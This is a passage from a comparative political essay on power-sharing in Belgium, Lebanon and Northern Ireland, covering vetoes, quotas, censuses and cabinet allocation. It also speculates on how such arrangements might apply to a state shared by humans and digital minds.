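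The minority can use the "alarm bell" against ordinary bills. Three-quarters of a language group's members trigger it by signing a motion declaring that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities. Parliament suspends the bill, and the cabinet has thirty days to give an opinion. The House then votes on the opinion or on an amended bill. A group can use the procedure only once against the same bill, and never against a budget. Formally, the alarm bell only delays a bill, but it works as a veto in practice because the bill goes to a cabinet in which neither side can outvote the other.

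Parties seem to have used the alarm bell very rarely. According to Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010), French-speaking parties used it on 29 April 2010 to stop Flemish parties from splitting the Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde electoral district. The district joined Brussels to 35 Flemish municipalities, and it was the only one where parties from both language groups competed for the same voters. The government had already fallen, so there was hardly a cabinet left to work out a compromise. Perhaps its use is rare because disputes serious enough to justify it tend to bring down the government first. Parliament later split the district, and Wikipedia's *Brussels (Chamber of Representatives constituency)* dates the separate Brussels constituency to 2014.

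### Self-rule by place and by language

Belgium has three regions and three communities, whose territories overlap. The regions are Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels-Capital. Each handles matters such as housing, public transport, the environment and parts of economic policy for everyone within its borders. The Flemish, French and German-speaking communities provide education, cultural and welfare services.

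In Brussels, the Flemish and French Communities have autonomy without separate territories. The Flemish Community is responsible for Dutch-language schools and the French Community runs its own, while the region runs the buses that take children to both. Families don't have to register as Dutch-speaking or French-speaking. Parents choose a community when they choose a school, and can choose differently for the next service they need.

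The double structure was a compromise. Flemish politicians preferred communities, which set one large group against another. French-speaking politicians preferred regions, because Wallonia and Brussels might then stand together against Flanders. Deschouwer and Van Parijs also see regions as practical, because people who share a territory need a single government for matters tied to it.

The Brussels region copies the federal guarantees, but Dutch speakers are the minority there. They hold 17 of the 89 seats in the regional parliament and two of the four ministerial posts, not counting the minister-president. A new government needs a majority in both language groups (Euronews, 2026), so nine Dutch-speaking members, about a tenth of the parliament, can prevent one from forming.

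### Peace and long waits for a government

Belgians have never fought a civil war over language. Brendan O'Leary, a political scientist who contributed a comment to the 2009 volume, points out that the country became a federation "without tumult". The chapter *Belgium* in *The 2020 International Review of Constitutional Reform* counts six substantial state reforms since 1970, which turned a unitary country into a federal one. Article 1 of the constitution has called Belgium a federal state since 1993, and voters have elected all three regional parliaments since 1995.

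Belgium has found it much harder to form governments. It had seven cabinets between 1977 and 1981, because none could find a lasting compromise on the new structure of the state. From 1991 to 2007, every federal government served its full term. In the 2007 election, Flemish parties promised to join a government only if it transferred more powers away from the centre, and French-speaking parties promised to refuse any such transfer. Both sides held out as long as they could, and it took until December to form even a caretaker cabinet.

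The next two deadlocks were longer. Belgium went a record 541 days without a full government after the June 2010 election (La Libre Belgique, 2026), and 494 days after the May 2019 election. The current government, a five-party coalition under the Flemish nationalist Bart De Wever, took office in February 2025, nearly eight months after the election.

That government almost fell in November 2026. De Wever offered his resignation on 2 November after his coalition failed to agree on €10 billion of spending cuts and tax increases, according to Xinhua's *Belgian PM tenders resignation over failed budget talks, king reserves decision* (2026). The king refused it four days later. After more talks failed, De Wever set a new deadline of 31 December, according to The Straits Times' *Belgian PM De Wever sets December 31 deadline for budget talks* (2026).

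However, each side of the coalition's split included both Flemish and French-speaking parties. The Brussels Times' *Belgian PM De Wever to offer resignation to King* (2026) reported that the Flemish socialists, the Flemish Christian Democrats and the French-speaking centrists wanted higher taxes on the wealthy. The French-speaking liberals and De Wever's own Flemish party opposed them. So Belgian politicians in government can still form alliances across the language line, although very few voters can vote for parties from the other language group.

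The Brussels region had a worse deadlock. Its June 2024 election produced no clear winner, and the French-speaking and Dutch-speaking parties each had to find a majority within their own language group before the two groups could agree. La Libre Belgique blamed the Flemish liberal party Open VLD for blocking one coalition after another because they either left out De Wever's party or planned to save too little money. By December 2025 Brussels had passed the federal record for time without a new government.

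The deadlock ended on 12 February 2026, after 613 days, or about a third of the parliament's five-year term. Seven parties reached a deal after almost three days of closed talks led by Georges-Louis Bouchez, a French-speaking liberal. Belga's *Brussels parties reach coalition agreement 613 days after elections* reports that he told them at the start that they would finish only when they had agreed how to balance the budget by 2029. The Brussels Times' *Dutch-language Brussels government deal now available* (2026) notes that the new government published its programme in Dutch six days after the French version.

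### What the guarantees achieved

One argument for the guarantees is that the Flemish majority has not been able to redesign the state against the will of the minority, yet has obtained a great deal of self-rule by agreement. Deschouwer and Van Parijs, who want to reform the system, accept that Belgian leaders kept finding compromises just as commentators began to write of a "regime crisis". Peace is weaker evidence for the rules of 1970, because the language dispute had not led to war in the 140 years before them either.

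Critics reply that the guarantees have cut politicians off from half the country. The Christian Democrats, liberals and socialists each split into a Flemish and a French-speaking party between 1968 and 1978. The only sizeable country-wide party today, the left-wing Workers' Party of Belgium, won 15 of the 150 House seats in 2024 and is not in the government. Deschouwer and Van Parijs complain in *Une circonscription fédérale pour tous les Belges* that much of the electorate can't judge half the members of the federal government at the polls. If a Walloon minister does badly, a voter in Antwerp can't vote against that minister's party.

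Voters may sometimes hold a party from the other language group to account indirectly. *La circonscription fédérale* (Bouhon, 2007) mentions the view that the Flemish socialists lost votes in June 2007 partly because of scandals in the French-speaking socialist party. But voters who do this punish one party for the conduct of another.

The guarantees are unlikely to have caused the party split, because it began two years before the constitutional reform of 1970. Bart Maddens, a political scientist in Leuven, argues that the two publics had already drifted apart and that party leaders kept the old parties together for as long as they could. But the rules now help to keep the parties separate, because every member of parliament belongs to a language group and most win their seats in districts where nearly every party belongs to the same group.

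Self-rule has also made deadlock less damaging. When the central government ran nearly everything, long delays in forming one put pressure on the currency and the public finances, and leaders had to reach a deal. Now the regions and communities carry on without a federal government, and the euro protects the country from a currency crisis. Deschouwer and Van Parijs also blamed the electoral calendar, because holding federal and regional elections in different years kept parties campaigning almost constantly. House elections now take place every five years, on the same day as European ones. But the calendar was at most part of the problem, because the regions also voted that day in 2019 and the federal government still took 494 days to form.

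### One constituency for the whole country

The Pavia Group, a group of academics from all the Belgian universities coordinated by Deschouwer and Van Parijs, proposed a centripetal correction in *Une circonscription fédérale pour la Chambre des représentants* (2007). A single constituency covering all of Belgium would elect 15 of the 150 members of the House, and voters would have a second vote for these seats. Most party leaders would probably stand in the new constituency, which would give them a reason to campaign in both languages.

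The plan reserves nine of the 15 seats for Dutch speakers and six for French speakers, so the balance stays the same however people vote. Without these quotas, a Fleming who voted for a French-speaking candidate might reduce the number of Flemish members, and the election would become a headcount of the two groups.

Parties could offer six French speakers, nine Dutch speakers or a mixed list of 15. In the group's example, votes earn a French-speaking list and a Dutch-speaking list six seats each and a mixed list three. The mixed list's most popular candidate speaks French and takes one of the six French-speaking seats, leaving only five for the French-speaking list. That list's sixth seat passes to a Dutch speaker on the mixed list, which ends with four. The rule therefore gives parties a small reward for working together.

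Horowitz liked the idea but thought the method too weak. He argued that parties would still win 90 per cent of the seats from their own group, and that they could hardly promise one thing in Flanders and another in the country-wide race. He suggested that a list should win seats only if it had support in more than one region. The Pavia Group had considered requiring 5 per cent of the vote in each region, but feared that nationalist parties would deliberately give up those seats and then campaign against the other parties by calling them collaborators.

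Laurent de Briey, a Belgian philosopher, objected that few people would give up a vote for their own side to support a candidate from the other. He proposed giving everyone a second vote, which they could use only for the other group's parties and which would count as a quarter of a vote. Deschouwer and Van Parijs answered that this would rule out mixed lists and encourage party leaders to trade votes in bulk. Maddens saw a contradiction in the original plan, which was meant to produce politicians for all Belgians but labelled each of them Flemish or French-speaking. He expects Flanders and Wallonia to become separate states eventually. Long before he became prime minister, De Wever dismissed the plan as "creationism", a late attempt to invent a Belgian nation.

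O'Leary preferred to change the cabinet. He would hand out ministries automatically in proportion to seats, so that no party could hold up forming a government. He would also require a majority of each group's ministers for decisions. On the 2007 results, this would have given two ministries to Vlaams Belang, a far-right party that the others refuse to govern with. Deschouwer and Van Parijs also expected it to move the deadlock from the coalition talks into the cabinet.

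The plan has never become law, although politicians keep returning to it. *Federale kieskring* (Hellings, Bacquelaine and Gennez, 2014) reported on it for a joint committee of both houses. A bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2024) proposed 20 country-wide seats, and a proposal by Merckx (2025) would open the constitution to revision for the same purpose. Any such revision requires an election and then a two-thirds majority in both houses, where many of the members who would have to vote for it owe their seats to the present system. Because the plan has not been tried, there is no evidence yet from Belgium on whether it would work.

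### Self-rule for humans and digital minds

Humans and digital minds would often share the same cities, and even the same buildings, so their self-rule would have to resemble the Belgian communities more than the regions. No state has tried this with digital minds, so what follows is an inference from Brussels. A matter suits separate self-rule if one group's decisions about it barely affect the other group's choices. In Brussels, this is true of language teaching but not of public transport.

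Humans could run their own schools, medical care and family law, and keep their own religious and funeral customs. Digital citizens could run their own education and culture, as well as repair and backup services, their nearest equivalent to medicine. They could also make rules for situations humans never face, such as who owns what after two minds merge their memories, or what happens to the property of a mind dormant for ten years. Their own courts could settle disputes between digital citizens. As in Brussels, membership could depend on which community's services someone uses, so a digital student could enrol at a human university without changing official identity.

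Digital citizens would probably have to share control of the rules on self-modification with humans, who would want some check on it. Both groups would remain under one parliament, so this kind of autonomy would not amount to a separate jurisdiction for digital minds.

Energy cannot be left entirely to each group's self-rule. Suppose the grid supplies 100 units, 60 to humans and 40 to digital citizens. If the digital population doubles and the shares stay fixed, each digital citizen gets half as much as before. Digital citizens can ask for some of the human share or build new power stations, which need land and fuel that humans may also want. Each group could decide how to use its own share, but the two groups would have to agree on the size of the shares, which is harder.

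Computing hardware would serve as housing for digital citizens, and Belgium gave power over housing policy to its territorial regions. A human might own a data centre that holds digital citizens, hospital records and a human-owned business. A fire or break-in there would affect them all, so two governments could not set different safety rules for the same machine.

Each group could decide how to spend its own budget, but raising the money separately would be much harder. If a human-owned company employed digital citizens and sold to both groups, each government could claim the right to tax the same profits. If tax rates differed, owners would try to move income to the group that taxed it less. A common treasury could collect the taxes and pay each group a grant, but the groups would then have to agree on the grants.

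Creating digital minds affects humans as well as the digital community, because each new digital citizen adds a vote and needs energy and hardware. Human companies could also create digital minds, so a rule that bound only the digital community would miss many of the creators. Belgium's communities don't need to regulate births because the balance between Dutch and French speakers changes slowly, whereas copying digital minds could reverse a majority between two elections.

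These four matters would have to stay with the central government, where deadlock would do far more harm than it does in Belgium. Belgians could wait 541 days for a federal government because the regions and communities kept working. For a digital mind running at a thousand times human speed, the same wait would last nearly 1,500 subjective years. The old energy shares would presumably stay in force during that time, however many digital citizens had arrived since the last agreement.

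## Lebanon: fixed religious quotas and no census since 1932

Lebanon divides the seats in its parliament among religious communities in fixed shares, and it has held no census since 1932 to show whether those shares match the population. The state recognises 18 communities, usually called sects. The largest are the Sunni and Shia Muslims and the Maronites, who belong to an Eastern church in communion with Rome. The Druze, a smaller community, count as Muslims under the quotas. The sects are predetermined groups in the strict sense, since the state names them and assigns each citizen to one through family registration.

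### A majority that depended on whom officials counted

Christians made up at least two-thirds of the population of Mount Lebanon, a district the Ottoman Empire governed under special rules from the 1860s. In September 1920 France, which had taken control after the First World War, added mostly Muslim towns and farmland to the district and proclaimed the state of Greater Lebanon. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, puts the Christian share of the enlarged state's population at about half.

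The numbers were so close that the religious balance depended on how emigrants were counted. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had emigrated, many to the Americas after the silk trade declined, and most of those who left were Christian. The French took a census in 1921 to allocate seats on a new council, and included emigrants only if they paid taxes, as about 40 per cent did. This compromise raised the Christian share from 50.8 to 53.4 per cent. Muslim leaders, who opposed separation from Syria, called for a boycott of the census.

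Muslim politicians asked for the 1932 census themselves, hoping it would bring them a fairer share of power. The same quarrel broke out again. The Maronite patriarch complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders complained about Armenian refugees. Some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* reprints the results by sect, which add up as follows.

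| Counted in 1932 | Christians | Muslims, including Druze |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 392,036 (49%) | 386,479 (49%) |
| Emigrants | 214,625 (85%) | 36,465 (14%) |
| Both | 606,661 (58%) | 422,944 (40%) |

Christians therefore had either a comfortable majority or a near tie. The total is uncertain too. The Monthly's figures add up to more than a million people, while Country Studies gives 861,399, also including Lebanese abroad. The political scientist Rania Maktabi, whom The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* quotes, argued in 1999 that the territory had a Muslim majority from the start, so numbers never justified Christian dominance.

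### The National Pact and Taif

When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five Muslim seats, and a similar ratio would apply to government posts. This gave Christians 54.5 per cent of the seats, roughly halfway between their share of residents and their share of everyone registered. Jaulin describes measures from 1932 to 1934 that limited how much emigrants counted in the ratios, and he treats these measures as a condition of any agreement. The ratio seems to reflect a bargain over whom to count as much as it reflects the population itself.

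The sects also had group autonomy without separate territories. *On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy* (Bishara, 2018) discusses the Lebanese scholar Antoine Messarra, who calls the system a federation based on persons because each sect runs its own family law and, in part, its own schools. The writer Michel Chiha had compared the sects to Swiss cantons in 1947. Bishara doubts the comparison. If family law were all that held the system together, a secular family code would end it, and he suspects sectarian politics is too entrenched for that.

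Civil war broke out in 1975 and lasted fifteen years. The Taif Agreement, which Lebanese deputies negotiated in Saudi Arabia in 1989, replaced the six-to-five ratio with an equal split and moved powers away from the Maronite president. Parliament has had 128 seats since 1992, 64 for Christians and 64 for Muslims, with a fixed number for each sect within each half. Taif also promised an eventual lower house without religious quotas and a senate to represent the sects, but Lebanon has neither.

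### Who elects the members for each sect

A quota reserves a seat for a sect but doesn't determine who can vote for that seat. Until 2018 Lebanon used a form of block vote. Each district had several seats, each reserved for a sect, and every voter had as many votes as there were seats. A Sunni voter could therefore help choose the Maronite members as well as the Sunni ones. Candidates competed only against others of their own sect, so if a district had two Maronite seats, the two Maronites with the most votes won them.

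Bogaards illustrates the consequence with a small, mostly Maronite district where Maronite voters fill two Maronite seats. If parliament merges the district into a larger one with a Muslim majority, the seats stay reserved for Maronites, but Muslim voters will probably decide who fills them. Suppose the merged district has 8,000 Maronite and 30,000 Muslim voters. If all the Maronites vote for candidates P and Q, while 25,000 Muslims vote for a list that includes two other Maronites, X and Y, then X and Y win by 25,000 to 8,000 without any Maronite votes.

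Bogaards calls this "uni-directional vote pooling", because one group's votes decide the other's representatives but not the reverse, as with Bosnia's Croat seat. In Lebanon it affected much of parliament. Jaulin cites the political scientist Elizabeth Picard's finding that under the districts of 1992 and 1996, Muslim voters elected most of the Christian deputies, so Christians could not use their half of the chamber to block anything. Parliament passed a new electoral law for almost every election, and the main dispute was over district boundaries.

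The 2017 law replaced the block vote with proportional representation in 15 districts, so a list with a narrow lead no longer wins every seat in a district. Voters choose one list and may mark one preferred candidate on it. A Muslim voter who marks a Muslim candidate has no further say in which of the list's Christian candidates are elected. But every seat is still reserved for a sect, and Bogaards concludes from the 2018 election that the change made little difference to the balance of power between sects.

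### Why both schools claim Lebanon

Lijphart bases his claim on these guarantees. The three top offices are reserved for the largest sects, which keeps those sects in government whatever the election result. Quotas give each sect a fixed share of seats, and each sect governs itself in matters of family law.

Horowitz wrote of Lebanon's elections in 1985 that a severely divided society had rarely placed "as high a premium on intraethnic competition and interethnic cooperation". Under the quotas, a Maronite could lose a seat only to another Maronite. In a mixed district, the way to beat that rival was to join a list with popular candidates from other sects and win their followers' votes. A politician who insulted the other sects would lose votes for the whole list.

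Both descriptions can be accurate, because the quotas and the block vote served different purposes. The incentive Horowitz admired depended on the quotas, since without reserved seats the sects would have competed directly against each other. It also depended on mixed districts, but the more politicians mixed them, the more a smaller sect could complain that other sects had chosen its representatives. According to Bogaards, few Lebanese scholars share Horowitz's enthusiasm. Both schools also have to explain why a country with their preferred features went to war.

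### Explaining 1975

The most familiar explanation for the civil war is that the religious quotas stayed fixed while the population changed. The Muslim population was growing faster than the Christian one, nobody would authorise a census, and the six-to-five ratio of Christians to Muslims in parliament lasted until after the war. The demographer Arnon Soffer argued in 1986 that the division of power no longer matched the population. The Taif Agreement changed the ratio, which suggests that it mattered to the people fighting.

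But the mismatch alone cannot explain the timing. If Maktabi is right, it had existed since the founding, and the system still lasted three decades. The gap is also wider today than in 1943. Christians then held 54.5 per cent of seats and made up about half of residents. They now hold half the seats and make up perhaps a third of registered citizens. Picard thinks the obsession with demography is misplaced, because Lebanon was never meant to work by majority rule.

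Outside intervention explains the timing better. Palestinian armed groups built up their forces in Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. They fought Israel across the border, Israel struck back, and the Lebanese split over whether the state should stop them. Syria sent in troops in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982. No formula for dividing seats could have kept those conflicts out of Lebanon. Lijphart, writing during the war, judged that power-sharing had worked well for more than thirty years and that its main weakness was its rigid shares.

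Armed factions turned the dispute into a war. Parties from several sects had militias, and the national army, which recruited from all of these sects, broke apart in 1976. A cabinet veto does little to restrain a group that can act without the cabinet. The most plausible explanation is that fixed shares left the state with no agreed way to settle a growing grievance, while militias and foreign backers gave politicians an alternative to settling it. One case is not enough to determine how much each of the three factors contributed.

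### From Doha to the missing election of 2026

Most militias disarmed after the war, but Hezbollah, a Shia party backed by Iran, kept its weapons. In May 2008 its fighters seized parts of Beirut in a dispute with the government. The Doha Agreement ended the crisis by giving the Hezbollah-led opposition 11 of 30 cabinet posts, just over a third and enough to block major decisions. To satisfy communal leaders, it also restored smaller electoral districts that were more uniform by religion. Christian voters gained control of more Christian seats as a result, and candidates had less reason to seek votes from other sects.

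The presidency was then vacant twice, for about 29 months from May 2014 and about 26 months from October 2022. Parliament needs two-thirds of its members present to elect a president, so a large enough bloc can prevent an election by staying away. In November 2014, during the first vacancy, deputies extended their own term for a second time, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Is sectarian strife in Mideast dimming Lebanon's 'beacon of democracy'?* reported. The parliament elected in 2009 sat until 2018.

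Lebanon's finances collapsed in late 2019. Banks shut depositors out of their savings, the government defaulted on its foreign bonds in March 2020, and the currency lost more than 90 per cent of its value. Many Lebanese blame the practice of dividing ministries among the parties, which let each party reward its followers and left none clearly responsible for the cost. This is plausible, but the central bank's borrowing and the war in neighbouring Syria also contributed, and countries without quotas have defaulted too.

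The deadlock broke after Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the war of 2024. In January 2025 parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun, as president. Nawaf Salam, who had presided over the International Court of Justice, formed a cabinet the next month. It had 24 ministers, half Christian and half Muslim. Hezbollah and its Shia ally Amal held too few posts to block decisions alone. On 2 March 2026 the cabinet banned Hezbollah's military activities. Hezbollah opened fire on Israel the same day, and a heavy Israeli bombardment followed.

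Voters were due to elect a new parliament in May 2026, but on 9 March deputies voted by 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to extend their own term by two years. *An Extension Under Fire* (Kayssi, 2026) reports that some 800,000 people had fled their homes and that nobody at the session thought the election could go ahead on time. The large Christian parties wanted a shorter delay, but the speaker, Nabih Berri, a long-time ally of Hezbollah, put only the two-year extension to the vote.

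The division of top offices made the delay seem more urgent. If parliament's term had run out, there would have been no Shia speaker. If the government had then fallen, the Sunni prime minister would have been a caretaker, and the Maronite president would have been the only leader with full powers. The war was only part of the reason for the delay, since deputies had been considering an extension before the fighting began, according to Reuters (2026). Kayssi suggests that a long delay also gave parties time for voters' anger about the war to fade.

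The Constitutional Council unanimously upheld the extension on 7 April but said that parliament should shorten it if conditions allowed, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years until 2028* (2026). By October politicians had made ten proposals to change the election law, including the rules for voters abroad, according to Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026). Talk of a further extension to 2030 had also begun, but nothing had been decided or agreed.

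Hezbollah's weapons remain the larger dispute. Salam said in June that Lebanon was 36 years late in extending the state's authority as Taif required (Naharnet's *Salam* (2026)). In early December he refused to lift the ban while Hezbollah's supporters protested in Beirut (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026)).

### Ending the quotas

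Lebanon has no official figures on the size of its sects. An official at the state statistics office told L'Orient Today, "We are not allowed to do this kind of counting." Private estimates vary, but all put Christians in a clear minority. *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (An-Nahar, 2019) gives a consultancy's estimate of 30.6 per cent of citizens. The Interior Ministry briefly posted voter lists online in 2016, and these can be compared with the quotas (The Nation, citing The Economist).

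| Sect | Share of voters, 2016 | Seats by quota | Seats in proportion to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shia | 29% | 27 | 37 |
| Sunni | 28% | 27 | 36 |
| Maronite | 21% | 34 | 27 |

Bogaards reports that Hezbollah and Amal want to abolish the quotas and elect parliament by proportional representation. They could instead ask for ten more Shia seats. The argument for abolishing the quotas is that every vote would count the same and no state office would have to decide how many Shia there are. The proposal resembles Lijphart's own advice to let groups define themselves through elections.

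The main Sunni party, the Future Movement, and many Christian parties see the proposal as a bid for dominance, and Bogaards agrees that it is meant to undermine power-sharing. The table only partly supports that fear, since the Shia are 29 per cent of voters, far from a majority. But two allied parties lead the Shia, whereas Christian and Sunni voters split among more rivals, and a united minority can lead a coalition against divided opponents. Hezbollah also has an army, so its opponents have reason to ask what would protect them without the quotas. Hezbollah and its allies can still be outvoted, however, as they lost their majority in 2022, according to The New Arab's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026).

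### Counting citizens who can be copied

Lebanon's fixed quotas went out of date slowly. Going by The Monthly's figures, the registered Muslim population grew by about 2.7 per cent a year between 1932 and 2006, and the Christian one by about 1.3 per cent. This difference reduced Christians from 58 per cent of the registered population to 35 per cent. In a state shared by humans and digital minds, copying digital minds could cause a similar shift within months.

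In this example, the same state of 10 million humans, whose digital population grows from 3 million to 30 million, has a parliament of 100 seats.

| Rule | Human and digital seats at founding | After growth | Citizens per seat after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fixed at founding | 77 and 23 | 77 and 23 | 130,000 humans; 1.3 million digital |
| Shares revised by census | 77 and 23 | 25 and 75 | 400,000 of each |
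| Equal shares for ever | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 200,000 humans; 600,000 digital |

Fixing each group's share of seats at the founding would start a race to make copies before the count, much as Lebanon's leaders fought over whether to count emigrants. Negotiators could limit this by counting only those who existed on a date that had already passed. Copies made after that date would win the digital group no seats, but if they increased its population tenfold, each digital citizen's vote would carry a tenth of the weight of a human's. The humans who benefited could veto any correction, and in Lebanon, Muslims waited 46 years for their share of seats to be corrected.

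Even then, digital minds might gain power by copying themselves. If all citizens voted for all seats, as under Lebanon's block vote, 30 million digital voters could choose the 77 human members as well. Separate voter rolls for humans and digital minds would prevent that, but a digital party could still copy its own supporters to defeat other digital parties.

Revising shares by census keeps votes equal but creates the strongest incentive to copy minds, because Bostrom and Shulman's warning about mass-produced voters then applies in full. A maker could create a million minds the day before the count and delete them the day after. Counting the average number over several years would make this less effective, but would also reward keeping unwanted minds running. Officials would have to decide whether to count citizens running on servers abroad, and the tax test of 1921 would favour whoever could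 pay for the most copies. Humans would lose two-thirds of their seats even if their population had not fallen. They would probably prevent the census, as Lebanese leaders have done, so shares that were meant to be revised regularly could end up frozen unless the count was automatic.

If humans and digital minds each held half the seats, no count would be needed to divide seats between them, and digital minds couldn't gain seats from humans by copying themselves. However, the larger group would have fewer seats per citizen. Humans would start with 200,000 citizens per seat against 60,000 for digital citizens, and the disadvantage would reverse once digital citizens outnumbered them. Equal shares would then protect humans from becoming a minority in parliament, as they have protected Lebanon's Christians.

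Limits on copying would help most where a census decides the shares. If the digital population doubled every six months, it would pass 10 million in under a year; with growth limited to 5 per cent a year, that would take about 25 years. Voters would have time to adjust, and makers could not win an election by paying for more copies. But in Lebanon, a gap in annual growth of little more than one percentage point shifted the balance greatly over a lifetime. Holding digital growth to the human rate would prevent such a shift, but it would also lock in the founding balance, and digital citizens would object that only their reproduction was limited.

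A limit also needs a rule about who becomes a citizen. Lebanese applicants for citizenship have to prove descent from someone in the 1932 census. A descent rule for digital minds would admit every copy of a citizen, because a copy resembles its original more closely than any child resembles its parent. Admission by government decision is also risky. A 1994 decree added about 202,500 citizens to Lebanon, counting later marriages and births, and 78.5 per cent of them were Muslim. The quotas fixed each sect's share of seats, but the new voters could still affect who won them.

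The state could instead let anyone make copies but withhold the vote from copies above the limit. Lebanon also has a human precedent for this. Most Palestinian refugees there, including many whose families arrived in 1948, have no citizenship, partly because most are Sunni and Lebanese leaders fear their votes would upset the balance between religious groups.

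## Northern Ireland: vetoes, declared identities and repeated collapse

Northern Ireland shares power between unionists, who want it to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Most unionists come from Protestant families and most nationalists from Catholic ones. Neither side is a majority. In the 2021 census, about 46 per cent of residents were Catholic or raised Catholic, and about 43 per cent had a Protestant or other Christian background. The present institutions date from the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, which followed three decades of violence known as the Troubles.

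Northern Ireland asks only the 90 members of its Assembly to declare a political identity, which each member chooses, whereas Lebanon registers every citizen by sect.

### What a vote needs to pass

After an election, each member registers as "unionist", "nationalist" or "other". The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. All but one of the others belonged to the Alliance Party, which takes no side on whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) began as the hard-line unionist party, and the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) is its more moderate rival. Sinn Féin, long the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), began as the hard-line nationalist party, and its more moderate rival is the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP).

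Most bills need only a simple majority, but some decisions need "cross-community support". This can be either parallel consent, which is a majority of members voting, including a majority of both unionists and nationalists, or a weighted majority, which is 60 per cent of members voting, including at least 40 per cent of each group. Electing the Speaker requires cross-community support and appointing the justice minister requires parallel consent, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Procedures and Protocols*. The Assembly can do no other business until members elect a Speaker.

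Suppose all 90 members vote on a measure that needs cross-community support. If every nationalist, every "other" and 14 unionists vote for it, it has 67 votes, or 74 per cent. It still fails, because 14 is only 38 per cent of the unionists. One more unionist vote would pass it. Yet 30 unionists and 30 nationalists could pass the same measure even if all 18 "others" opposed it.

A petition of concern applies this test to a vote that would otherwise need only a simple majority. Under the original rules, any 30 members could lodge one on any subject, even if they all came from one party.

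### Sharing out the ministries

The first minister and the deputy first minister have equal powers, despite their titles. Under the 1998 rules the Assembly elected them as a pair by parallel consent, so the pair needed votes from both sides. The St Andrews Agreement of 2006 replaced that election with nomination. The largest party nominates the first minister and the largest party on the other side nominates the deputy first minister, so neither party has to vote for its opponent's choice. If either minister resigns, the other loses office too, and both posts stay vacant until the parties fill them together.

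Bogaards points out that a mutual veto becomes centripetal when it applies to an election, because the winner then needs support in every group that could block the result. The 2006 change therefore removed a centripetal rule. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, two leading consociational scholars, welcomed the change because they blamed the old rule for making the posts hard to fill.

Seven of the other ministries go to parties by the d'Hondt method, a formula that the Belgian lawyer Victor d'Hondt devised in the 1880s for sharing out parliamentary seats. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method* gives the formula as S / (1 + M), where S is a party's number of Assembly seats and M is the number of ministries it already has. The party with the highest result chooses a ministry, its M rises by one, and the calculation starts again. The justice ministry counts towards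 M, but the posts of first minister and deputy first minister don't.

The parties used the method in February 2024, when they returned to government on the basis of the 2022 election. Alliance had already won the justice ministry, so its count started at 17 seats divided by 2.

| Choice | Sinn Féin (27 seats) | DUP (25) | Alliance (17) | UUP (9) | SDLP (8) | Party that chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
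| 1 | 27 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 2 | 13.5 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP |
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 4 | 9 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP |
| 5 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin |
| 6 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | UUP |
| 7 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8 | Alliance |

Sinn Féin and the UUP tied for the fifth choice of ministry, and Sinn Féin took it because it had more first-preference votes. This matches the allocation The Journal reported at the time. According to Irish Echo's *Tectonic plates shift at Stormont as Michelle O'Neill takes First Minister position*, Sinn Féin took the economy, finance and infrastructure, the DUP took education and communities, the UUP took health, and Alliance took agriculture. The SDLP narrowly missed a ministry and went into opposition.

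D'Hondt is the kind of automatic allocation O'Leary recommended to Belgium, and it settles who gets which ministry without months of bargaining. But it starts only after the parties have filled the posts of first and deputy first minister, and either of the two largest parties can refuse to do that.

### Peace without steady government

The Troubles killed about 3,500 people in a small population, nearly 500 of them in 1972. Since 2004, political violence has killed fewer than ten people each year. This decline can't be credited to the institutions alone. The IRA and the main loyalist armed groups, which fought on the unionist side, had already declared ceasefires in 1994. The Agreement also covered prisoners, policing, weapons and relations with Dublin, and the peace survived long periods when the Assembly did not meet.

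The UK government transferred powers to Northern Ireland's new government in December 1999. Northern Ireland has spent almost ten of the 27 years since then without a full government of its own.

| Interruption | Length | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | 3½ months | The IRA had not begun to give up its weapons |
| August and September 2001 | one day each | London bought time to refill the post of first minister |
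| October 2002 to May 2007 | 4 years 7 months | Allegations of IRA spying at Stormont, the seat of the Assembly |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | 3 years | Sinn Féin's deputy first minister resigned over a mismanaged heating subsidy |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | 2 years | The DUP's first minister resigned over trade rules |

The British government ordered the suspensions of 2000 to 2002. Parties caused the two later collapses through the joint office. JURIST's *UK/Northern Ireland dispatch* (2024) explains that in 2022 the DUP wanted to end post-Brexit rules that treated Northern Ireland differently from the rest of the United Kingdom. The party could not change those rules in the Assembly, because they came from an agreement between London and the European Union, but it could bring down the government in protest. Some ministers stayed on as caretakers until October 2022. The DUP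 also refused to help elect a Speaker, so the Assembly could not sit.

Members used the petition of concern far more widely than protecting a group's vital interests would require. They lodged more than 100 in the 2011–2016 Assembly, most of them from the DUP, which had enough seats to act alone. Two petitions in 2015 concerned subjects that do not obviously set unionists against nationalists. Nationalists used one against welfare cuts, and in November the DUP used another to block same-sex marriage, which the Assembly had supported by 53 votes to 52.

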